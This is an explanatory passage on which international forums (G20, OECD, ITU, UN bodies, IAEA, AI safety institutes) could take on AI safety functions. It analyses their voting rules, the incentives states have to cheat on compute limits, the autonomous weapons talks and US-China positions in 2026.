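# Which AI safety functions existing international forums can take on

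## The functions, the forums and what each function requires

International AI safety governance is the work governments do together to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause serious harm. Most of it is recent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. The United States was not a member then, and it did not adopt the recommendation when it rejoined in 2023. At the first AI Safety Summit, held in the United Kingdom in November 2023, twenty-eight countries agreed to commission a scientific report, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment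 for International Peace, a think tank in Washington.

Governments do this work through forums, which are standing bodies or regular meetings where they act together, with or without a treaty. Each forum has its own members, staff, money and mandate (the tasks its members have authorised it to do). Given these features, which safety tasks could each forum do now?

The answer depends on the task. Governments can split the work into six functions, a function being one separable task:

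- Assessing the science: a panel of researchers from many countries writes a yearly report on what AI models can do and how they fail.
- Agreeing principles: ministers adopt a short text in which they promise to keep AI systems under human oversight.
- Writing standards: engineers publish a specification for how a company should test a model and record the results before selling it.
- Sharing incidents: a regulator learns that a chatbot has given patients dangerous medical advice and warns regulators in other countries where hospitals use the same model.
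- Testing models: two governments' laboratories run the same evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do) on a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.
- Monitoring computing power, or compute: inspectors count the AI chips in a data centre and compare the total with the number the country declared.

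### The forums

Several forums come up repeatedly in discussions of who should carry out AI safety functions. The G20 is a yearly meeting of the leaders of large economies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for digital technologies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish technical standards for AI, so they are treated as one forum here. The UN General Assembly and Security Council are the UN's main political bodies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The newest forum is a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Some of these institutes now use "security" or another word instead of "safety" in their names.

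| Forum | Members | Secretariat (permanent staff) | Money | Legal power | United States and China both inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | None; the country holding the year's presidency runs it | No common budget | None; leaders issue declarations | Yes |
| OECD | About 40 mostly high-income countries | Yes, in Paris | EUR 352 million (2024) | Can bind members, but its AI principles are a recommendation | United States only |
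| ITU | 194 states, plus over 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies | Yes, in Geneva | CHF 160.1 million (2026) | Its radio rules bind members; its technical standards are voluntary | Yes |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Yes, in Geneva | Members' fees and sales of standards | None, unless a law refers to a standard | Yes, through their standards bodies |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | UN Secretariat, New York | UN budget, from members' assessed contributions | Recommends | Yes |
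| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | UN Secretariat, New York | UN budget, from members' assessed contributions | Can bind every UN member | Yes, each with a veto |
| IAEA | About 180 states | Yes, in Vienna, with inspectors | Members' assessed contributions | Inspects nuclear material under agreements with states | Yes |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its launch in 2024 | None; the institutes' own staff do the work | Each government pays for its own institute | None | United States only, at launch |

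The ITU's governing council approved a modest budget of CHF 327.2 million for 2026 and 2027 together (*Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027*, 2025). More than half of that pays for the general secretariat. The sector that writes telecommunication standards gets CHF 13.9 million in 2026, under a tenth of the year's total. By comparison, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), a working paper for the UN University, puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at hundreds of millions of dollars. The ITU can manage on this budget because its member companies and universities send their own engineers to do much of the drafting. According to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, its Secretary-General sorts its AI work into solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy, and the agency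 has asked for additional funding to support this work.

Member states supply about two thirds of the ITU's planned revenue, and each state chooses its own class of contribution. An unhappy member therefore has some room to pay less without leaving. The IAEA instead assigns each member a share, using a scale derived from the UN's.

The OECD has more money and fewer members. Of the EUR 352 million listed in its *Member countries budget contributions*, all members together contribute EUR 229.9 million, partly in equal shares and partly according to the size of their economies. The remaining EUR 122.1 million pays for programmes that interest only some members, who fund them under separate agreements. A few member governments could fund an AI safety programme this way without asking the others for money.

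The United States and China sit in six of the eight forums, but membership does not reliably show what a country will let a forum do. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) studies 327 official documents on AI, dated 2015 to 2024, from the G20 and three regional groupings. It describes the G20 as a "diplomatic hub" in which geopolitical competitors agree on minimum norms. The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the December summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. South Africa, a founding member, has no place at that summit, according to *G20 en Doral* (Menéndez). The G20 has no secretariat to carry work over from one year to the next, so it depends heavily on what each host wants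 from it.

Elections for the ITU's leadership had become increasingly contentious, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, but in November 2026 the American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term unopposed. She received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. At the same conference in Doha, 179 states reached consensus on a work programme that includes AI. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they agreed to promote secure and interoperable uses of AI, to support international AI standards that make networks more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills. Few governments would oppose such general aims, so agreement on them is weak evidence of how the same states would receive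 a proposal to test frontier models.

### Five requirements

A forum can take on a function only if it has technical staff, access to the relevant information, a membership that includes the states that matter, and the ability to act quickly enough and to carry on when a member cheats or leaves. How much of each it needs depends on the function.

A forum would have trouble getting information about frontier models because companies hold most of it. Hausenloy and Dennis observe that a few private firms, most of them American, have most of the safety expertise and computing power. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without permission, but researchers who study the effects of digital technology often cannot get the data they need. Bak-Coleman and others have raised this lack of access as an objection to a science panel modelled on the climate one. *International AI Institutions* (Maas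 and Villalobos, 2023) includes this objection in its review of proposals for new AI bodies.

A forum need not employ its own technical staff. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, relied on 234 scientists from 66 states for a recent assessment that drew on 14,000 papers. Borrowed experts suit a report or a standard because their work ends when the document is finished. Testing requires the same people to keep up with new models month after month and to know their own tools well. Hausenloy and Dennis called the evaluation methods of 2023 primitive. They also pointed out limits that better methods do not remove. A test can find a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none, and some abilities appear only after release.

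Which states matter depends on the function. Principles and incident reports benefit from nearly every country that joins, since people use the same models everywhere. An agreement on compute needs far fewer members because, as Ho and colleagues point out, a small number of countries hold the cloud industry and the chip supply chain. Most UN members could stay out with little effect, but losing one chip-making country could leave a large gap in the agreement. For frontier models, the countries whose firms build them matter most, including both the United States and China.

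Speed matters because AI models become outdated quickly. When Ho and colleagues wrote, models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The ITU's highest conference normally meets every four years. Members passed a resolution on AI at the Bucharest conference in the autumn of 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next conference was not until November 2026. The ITU's study groups can write standards between conferences, but a substantial change of mandate usually has to wait for the next one.

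The last requirement concerns what happens when a member lies or leaves. If a government quits a science panel, the rest can still read the report. An agreement in which each country limits itself only because the others do is much more fragile, since one secret breach can undo it. Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out of such agreements for fear that others will cheat in secret. They also note that negotiators struggled to agree on verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to do so for the Biological Weapons Convention. Verification means checks by others that a state or company is doing what it promised. Rules that serve a country's own interests hold up better. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, adopt its standards because they see an advantage in them.

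Writing a code of principles and inspecting chips require very different things of a forum. To write a code, officials circulate a draft, negotiate the wording and publish a text they can all accept. They need no secret information, and a few policy staff can run the process. A code gains influence with each large country that signs, but it can go ahead without one, as UNESCO's recommendation did without the United States. A year's delay does limited harm, because principles such as human oversight go out of date slowly. If a member ignores the code, the others lose some credibility but face no new danger.

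Now suppose that the same governments agree to limit very large training runs and to inspect each other's chips. Each state declares where its large data centres are and how many AI chips each one holds. Inspectors travel to the sites, count the chips and check them against sales records. They report any mismatch, and the members decide what to do about it. Here all five requirements are demanding:

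- The host state has to open sites that it may regard as military or commercial secrets, to inspectors who may include a rival's nationals.
- The forum needs people who know the hardware. The IAEA has inspectors, but their expertise and their mandate are nuclear.
- Without the United States and China, the inspectors would miss most of the chips that matter.
- The rules have to change often. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a limit that catches every dangerous training run one year may miss some the next.
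- One hidden data centre could defeat the purpose, and mere suspicion of one could lead other members to leave.

Any of the forums in the table with a policy staff could produce the code. None could carry out the inspection today.

Ho and colleagues describe forms of monitoring that range from mild to intrusive. The mildest is self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change, where countries report on their own progress. Bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization go further, examining whether a country's regulations and enforcement meet their standards without policing each airline. The most intrusive form is inspection of the kind the IAEA carries out. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is for states to agree to it. A forum that cannot inspect a data centre may still be able to collect declarations about one, so it is worth assigning parts of a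 function as well as whole functions.

### Adapting old bodies or building new ones

Many proposals in 2023 called for a new institution. OpenAI's founders suggested an IAEA for superintelligence, and others wanted a counterpart to the IPCC. Maas and Villalobos counted forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to organisations that enforce restrictions or distribute benefits. They also describe other approaches, in which governments rely on the reach of their own laws abroad, apply existing international rules to AI as they stand, or change an existing body's work to cover AI. They concentrate on new institutions because these might respond better to the novelty and high stakes of advanced AI. But they acknowledge obstacles to creating them. States have lately tended to extend old norms and adapt old bodies, the United States has shifted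 from treaties towards non-binding agreements, and international organisations may be losing some of their central place in world politics.

Ho and colleagues instead start with what needs doing, then ask who should do it. Some of their eight functions match the six above, such as building consensus on risks and setting standards. Others go beyond safety in the narrow sense, including building frontier AI jointly and giving poorer countries access to it. They group the functions into four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a governance organisation that sets standards and might check compliance, a collaborative that would spread access, and a joint safety research project. They leave open whether each institution should be new or grow out of an existing one. For five of the eight functions, including compliance monitoring and help with putting standards into practice, they could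 list no existing international effort. The network of AI safety institutes, which came a year later, has since taken up some of the research.

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* makes the case for spreading the work over several bodies. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge of the whole, like the treaties, funds, UN agencies and city networks that deal with climate change. Work can go ahead on several fronts at once without waiting for a treaty, and membership can differ for each, so China can take part in one task and not another. On this view some functions may need a new institution, but more often governments will extend the mandate of an existing one. One drawback is that nobody is responsible for filling gaps or ending duplication. Another is that a government that dislikes the rules in one forum can move to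 another or start a rival, which is a particular danger when that government is the United States or China. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning of how badly such a system can fragment.

Turobov and colleagues argue that what rules do matters more than what they look like. In the documents they studied, different forums pursue the same aims with different tools. To reduce bias in AI systems, for instance, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum uses regulatory trials, while the African Union calls for datasets that represent Africans. This supports letting forums use their own methods on subjects such as bias, but less so for counting chips, where two forums using different methods would get different totals.

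The UN's role is a separate dispute. Hausenloy and Dennis think the UN should build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation alone, at least for now, because it has little technical capacity, the expertise sits in a few American firms, and no existing institution offers a model to copy directly. Work on norms would use the UN's standing as a meeting place for every country while technical capacity grows elsewhere. This fits awkwardly with their own observation that principles and guidelines have so far had limited impact on AI. Part of their answer is to give the norms more content. They want the UN to push for common practice on risk assessments, model evaluations and hardware controls, and to have companies submit their safety plans to international scrutiny.

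UN officials see a broader role for the UN. A white paper by a working group of over 40 UN entities (United Nations, 2024) also puts the UN's power to convene at the centre, but lists monitoring and enforcement among the areas where its experience could help. This is the UN's account of its own strengths, so it needs some discounting, and the working group itself acknowledges limits. It recommends that the UN invest in its own AI expertise, and warns that inspection methods in aviation, shipping and nuclear energy were designed for subjects quite unlike AI, which is far more decentralised.

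Much of the disagreement over whether to use existing bodies or create new ones is about why the existing ones fall short. If they lack money, staff or a broad enough mandate, their members can fix that, and would have to find the same money and staff for a new body anyway. A new body also takes time to found. Roberts, cited by Maas and Villalobos, points out that nearly two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. If the problem is that the United States and China will not show each other their data centres, a new body that included both would have the same problem. A new body does have one clear advantage: its founders choose its members. The governments that launched the network of AI safety institutes in 2024 chose to start without China. Ho and colleagues see why a small club of aligned countries might deal with an urgent risk first, but they add that countries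 left out at the start may be harder to bring in later.

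## How voting rules and rivalry limit a forum

A forum's voting rules limit what its members can do together. Some forums let a single member block a proposal, while others let a majority pass it over objections, though the result rarely binds governments that voted against it. One government may therefore block a safety rule, or the rule may pass but achieve little because governments that opposed it ignore it.

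### How each forum decides

The G20 has no founding treaty and so no written voting rule. Its members work by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no member objects. Because this is a custom, members can disagree about what it requires. In November 2025 the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit and objected to any leaders' declaration issued without its agreement. The other members adopted one anyway, but it did not commit the United States to anything.

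The OECD's 1960 founding convention requires "mutual agreement" between all members for decisions and recommendations, unless they unanimously choose another rule for a special case. Under Article 6, however, a member that abstains does not block a measure, which then applies to all the other members. A government with doubts about an AI rule can therefore abstain without having to defend a veto.

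Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote. Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority on important questions, such as peace and security or the budget, and a simple majority on others. Abstentions do not count toward either total. A large majority can therefore act against the wishes of a powerful state, as it did in 2026 when it appointed a scientific panel on AI over American objections. But the Assembly's resolutions on matters outside the UN's own budget and organisation are only recommendations.

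Article 27 of the UN Charter makes the Security Council's binding power hard to use. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it unless it is procedural. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. A veto can also end existing monitoring. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, and the panel shut down a month later.

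A state consents to IAEA inspections by concluding a safeguards agreement with the agency. The agency's 35-state Board can then find the state in breach without its further consent. Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, this takes a majority of those present and voting, while the budget needs two thirds. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not block it. The Board can report a breach to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action there.

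The IAEA's sequence is appealing for AI because governments would consent once, when they joined, and could not then veto each finding against them. But the sequence would not persuade a government to join.

### The arithmetic of consensus

Suppose each member of a consensus forum has an independent 5% chance of blocking a given proposal. The proposal passes only if nobody blocks it, so a forum of n members passes it with probability 0.95ⁿ. The table compares consensus with the other rules, assuming that every member that does not oppose the proposal votes for it and that any permanent member of the Security Council that opposes it uses its veto.

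| Deciding body | Rule | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 members, about the size of the G20 | Consensus | 36% |
| 38 members, the size of the OECD | Consensus | 14% |
| 193 members, the size of the UN | Consensus | 0.005% |
| UN Security Council, 15 members | Nine votes and no veto | 77% |
| IAEA Board, 35 members | Majority | Over 99.9% |
| UN General Assembly, 193 members | Two-thirds majority | Over 99.9% |

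If each member independently had a 5% chance of blocking a decision, every 13 or 14 extra members would halve the chance of consensus. A forum of 193 would have an even chance only if each member blocked less than 0.4% of the time. The OECD, with 38 members, would reach consensus 14% of the time at the 5% rate, but its rules let members abstain without blocking. If half of its objectors abstained, the figure would rise to 38%.

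Governments do not act independently, so the formula's forecasts can be badly wrong. It would have given the 179 states at the ITU's Doha conference about a 0.01% chance of reaching consensus, yet they did.

One reason is that governments act in blocs. The members of the European Union (EU), for example, often settle a common position before a meeting. If all 193 UN members belonged to ten blocs, and each bloc independently had a 5% chance of blocking, the chance of consensus would be about 60%.

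Governments also differ in how likely they are to object. Most have no strong view on most AI proposals, while one or two may care a great deal. Take a forum of 20 in which 18 members each have a 1% chance of blocking a proposal and the other two each have a 40% chance. The average is still about 5%, but the proposal passes 30% of the time. Without those two members, it would pass 83% of the time. In a forum of 193, with 190 members at 0.1% and three at 30%, the chance of passing is 28%, thousands of times higher than the simple formula gives. A forum's prospects therefore depend less on how many members it has than on whether one of them is determined to object.

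Side deals, such as a trade concession or a post for one of its officials, can win such a government over. They also give governments a reason to object to text they have no problem with, since they could get something in return for dropping the objection.

The easiest way to remove an objection is to weaken the wording. If vaguer language cuts each member's chance of blocking from 5% to 0.5%, a forum of 193 members reaches consensus 38% of the time instead of almost never. Sponsors may also drop a strong proposal before the meeting because they expect someone to block it, and that failure never appears in the record. A forum may therefore adopt nearly every text put before it because its members agree or because drafters have learned what to leave out, and counting its declarations won't show which.

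### Coordination and cheating

Governments that agree on a text still have to act on it, and whether they do depends on what each gains by breaking the agreement.

Suppose countries A and B need a common format for reports of AI incidents. A already uses format 1 and B uses format 2. Each cell in the table shows the benefit to A, then the benefit to B. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
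|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Choosing a shared format is a coordination problem. A and B may disagree about which one to use, since each would rather keep its own. But once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching alone, so the agreement needs no inspectors.

Now suppose that A and B have promised to keep their AI training runs below a certain size.

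| | B keeps the limit | B secretly exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A secretly exceeds it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each side does better by exceeding the limit, whatever the other does. If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by exceeding it and 3 by keeping it. If B exceeds it, A gets 1 by exceeding it and 0 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both exceed the limit and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

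Inspection can change these payoffs. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a breach, and L the loss that the cheater then suffers. Cheating on an honest partner is worth 4 − dL, so A does better by keeping the limit whenever dL is greater than 1. The same condition holds if B is cheating. Inspectors must catch more than half of all breaches if the loss is 2, and more than a fifth if it is 5. Weak inspection can work if the penalty is heavy, but in the Security Council the heaviest penalties need the consent of the United States, Russia and China.

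Even without inspectors, a country can threaten to abandon the limit permanently if it discovers a breach. Whether this deters its rival depends on how long a breach stays hidden. If, compared with keeping the limit, a cheater gains 1 unit a year until discovery, loses 2 a year afterwards, and values each year at 80% of the one before, cheating is worthwhile when discovery takes five years but not when it takes four or less. The calculation assumes that the cheater cannot turn its head start into a permanent advantage. A government that expects a few years' lead in AI to be decisive has little reason to fear later retaliation.

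Governments may see their choice differently. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that the United States and China share an interest in keeping rogue AI systems from getting loose. If each thought a larger training run was dangerous to itself as well, exceeding the limit alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. A would then do best to keep the limit, but only if it thought B was more than 50% likely to do the same. Each side would mainly need reassurance, and even imperfect inspection could provide enough. Much of the disagreement over whether rivals can agree on AI limits is about which of these two sets of numbers better matches what the governments believe.

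Most of the six functions contain some of each problem:

| Function | Coordination | Where cheating may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Settling on a shared account of the evidence | Leaving the cost to other countries |
| Agreeing principles | Using the same terms and aims | Ignoring a promise that would slow a country's own companies |
| Writing standards | Choosing one specification | Claiming to meet a standard without paying to do so |
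| Sharing incidents | Using one reporting format | Hiding an incident that embarrasses the government or its companies |
| Testing models | Using the same methods | Holding back the strongest model, or ignoring a bad result |
| Monitoring compute | Counting chips in the same way | Hiding a data centre |

Scientific work and standard-setting are mostly coordination problems, while the main problem in monitoring compute is cheating, at least when countries use it to enforce limits. Incident sharing and testing first require countries to agree on formats and methods, and become harder when a government has to hand over something it would rather keep.

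Majority voting suits coordination problems, such as choosing a reporting format. Once most members use one format, the rest gain by adopting it, so the majority can choose and expect dissenters to follow. Under consensus, one member can hold up a choice that would have served nearly everyone. Majority voting achieves much less when countries can gain by cheating, because an outvoted government still has a reason to ignore the result. Agreements on these problems need the willing consent of the countries they are meant to restrain, and a way to check that those countries comply.

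### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have tried for more than a decade to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each party independently had a 5% chance of blocking it, a proposal would pass about 0.14% of the time.

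The parties held their first informal meeting on the subject in 2014 and set up a formal group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The General Assembly can vote by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. The resolution led to consultations in New York the next year but produced no rules.

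The convention's members met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the text then lost its strength in stages:

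| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with its main terms in dispute; "consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly restates existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
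| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes for Lex International, the account's publisher, and openly criticizes the outcome. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a legal news report, confirms the main points. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States argued for voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

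The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the result a "significant step forward", and the group's mandate did advance. The previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to draft the instrument itself. But that is slow progress for three years of work, and the United States and Russia will be able to block a binding protocol in 2028, just as they could in 2026.

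The conference fit the pattern of uneven objections better than the simple formula. A few governments resisted, and the majority weakened its own text to keep them in the negotiations. This does not show whether Russia or the United States, the two main opponents, would have held out alone. Russia objected longest, according to Løvold, and the United States may have found it convenient to let Russia take the blame.

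The consensus rule was only part of the reason for the failure. With 98 states in favour or open to the idea, a two-thirds vote could probably have opened negotiations, but a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so the United States and Russia could still have stayed out. States also have an incentive to cheat, because an army that gives up autonomous weapons while its enemy keeps them is at a disadvantage. Cheating may also be hard to detect, since an inspector may see no difference between a drone that needs a human's approval and one that needs only a software update to operate without it. Majority voting would have given the willing states a treaty sooner, but their rivals would still have had reasons to reject it.

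Supporters of a treaty can look to landmines for a precedent. In the 1990s, governments frustrated with the same convention negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines elsewhere. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 five members near Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) moved to withdraw because they feared they might need the mines. The ban had lasted more than 25 years without the largest military powers, and it still binds most of its members. It came under strain among the states most endangered by a neighbour that might cheat or stay out.

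An agreement on compute could work without Russia, which has a small share of the AI industry. But in a UN forum that decides by consensus, Russia would have the same power to block the agreement as the United States or China.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

In 2026 the United States refused to accept global rules on AI but was somewhat willing to make limited promises to China. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to the Associated Press report *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach 2026). Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management. He told the other leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump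 opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS 2026). That statement is broad enough to cover almost any binding agreement, though it leaves room for voluntary measures.

On the same day, Trump met President Xi Jinping and reached what looked like a small agreement on safety. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. When asked what the minimum was, he said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The agreement set no threshold, test or deadline, so neither government could prove that the other had broken it.

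The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva argued against negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, because the United States was willing to state a principle to one rival and interpret it for itself, but not to let 128 states write a legal rule. The word "major" also leaves a good deal of room for interpretation, since most attacks that an autonomous drone might carry out would not count as major military actions.

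Both accounts of Shenzhen come from American officials, and American statements on AI changed quickly during the year. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that in September, on the eve of an earlier summit in Washington, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed. Two days later the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A plan for any forum is therefore fragile if it relies on what either president said in a given month.

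China's public position is friendlier to international institutions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen talks Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi also offered 20 million dollars for APEC cooperation, some of it for institutions working on digital technology and data flows. China has pursued AI diplomacy through the UN, the BRICS group of large emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that includes Russia (The Next Web, June 2026). The United States is absent from these forums or easily outvoted in them. China's support for the UN fits its interests as well as its stated principles, and it has not yet had to respond to a UN request to inspect its data centres.

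Neither government trusts the other much. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Each country sees the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy, according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). Unofficial talks have continued despite this distrust. The think tank Brookings has run a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing, in which experts explore ideas before their governments commit to anything. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the organisers credit its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Mutual interest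 is enough for a coordination problem, but limits on compute would also need inspection, because each country would be relying on the other's honesty.

The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so European governments depend less on a global forum for regulation, though they depend heavily on American companies for the models. Tension among allies over "AI sovereignty", broadly a country's control over the AI it relies on, was building before the G7 summit of rich democracies in June, according to Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the summit's compromise, a circle of "trusted partners" in which selected states and companies would get access to advanced American models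 if they accepted conditions on use and oversight that satisfied the United States. A company that broke the conditions could lose its access, a penalty that no UN resolution can impose. But Washington would decide who qualifies, and China would be outside.

Middle powers have tended to seek binding rules where they can and to avoid choosing a side. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push in Geneva for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Several of these are also small states, which have good reason to prefer law to private bargains between great powers. Small and poor countries have the most to gain from majority voting, because they have little influence elsewhere and Togo's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as the American one. The Next Web observed that developing countries had no say in the G7's trusted-partner plan and often cannot afford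 business subscriptions to the leading AI models.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has offered those countries another forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 with a headquarters in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services and the promotion of safe and ethical AI among its aims. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

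The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). That makes at least 36 signatories, a good number for a body proposed a year earlier, but the United States is not among them. The July and August announcements cover only signatures, which are an early step. Governments usually have to ratify a founding treaty before it takes effect, and a working organisation also needs staff, money and a programme.

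WAICO and the G7's plan both use access to AI to attract countries, WAICO through a treaty open to many governments and the G7 through a list that the United States controls. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held a week after the Shanghai signing, fairly describes the result.

WAICO's likely uses for AI safety are narrow. Training officials, sharing technology and agreeing common terms are mostly coordination, and its members can do these without American consent. It could not test American frontier models or count American chips. It might one day collect information about Chinese models and chips, but its founders have announced no such plan, and a rival would have little reason to believe figures from an organisation based in Shanghai and founded on China's initiative. WAICO may also draw governments away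 from forums that include both powers, or give them more bargaining power inside those forums. Brazil, for example, belongs to the G20, helped to lead the majority in Geneva and is now a founding member of WAICO.

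## Scientific assessment and technical help for governments

Governments that disagree about AI rules can still use the same account of what the technology does and how it fails. A forum that produces one has to choose experts, gather evidence, draft a report, get it approved and present it to governments. It needs little legal power for any of these steps, and it can borrow the scientists. Approval causes the most trouble because governments take a long time over it and can strike out what they dislike. But once they have approved a text, they find it harder to dispute.

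### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General publishes selection criteria, invites applications and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. UN staff may not serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs.

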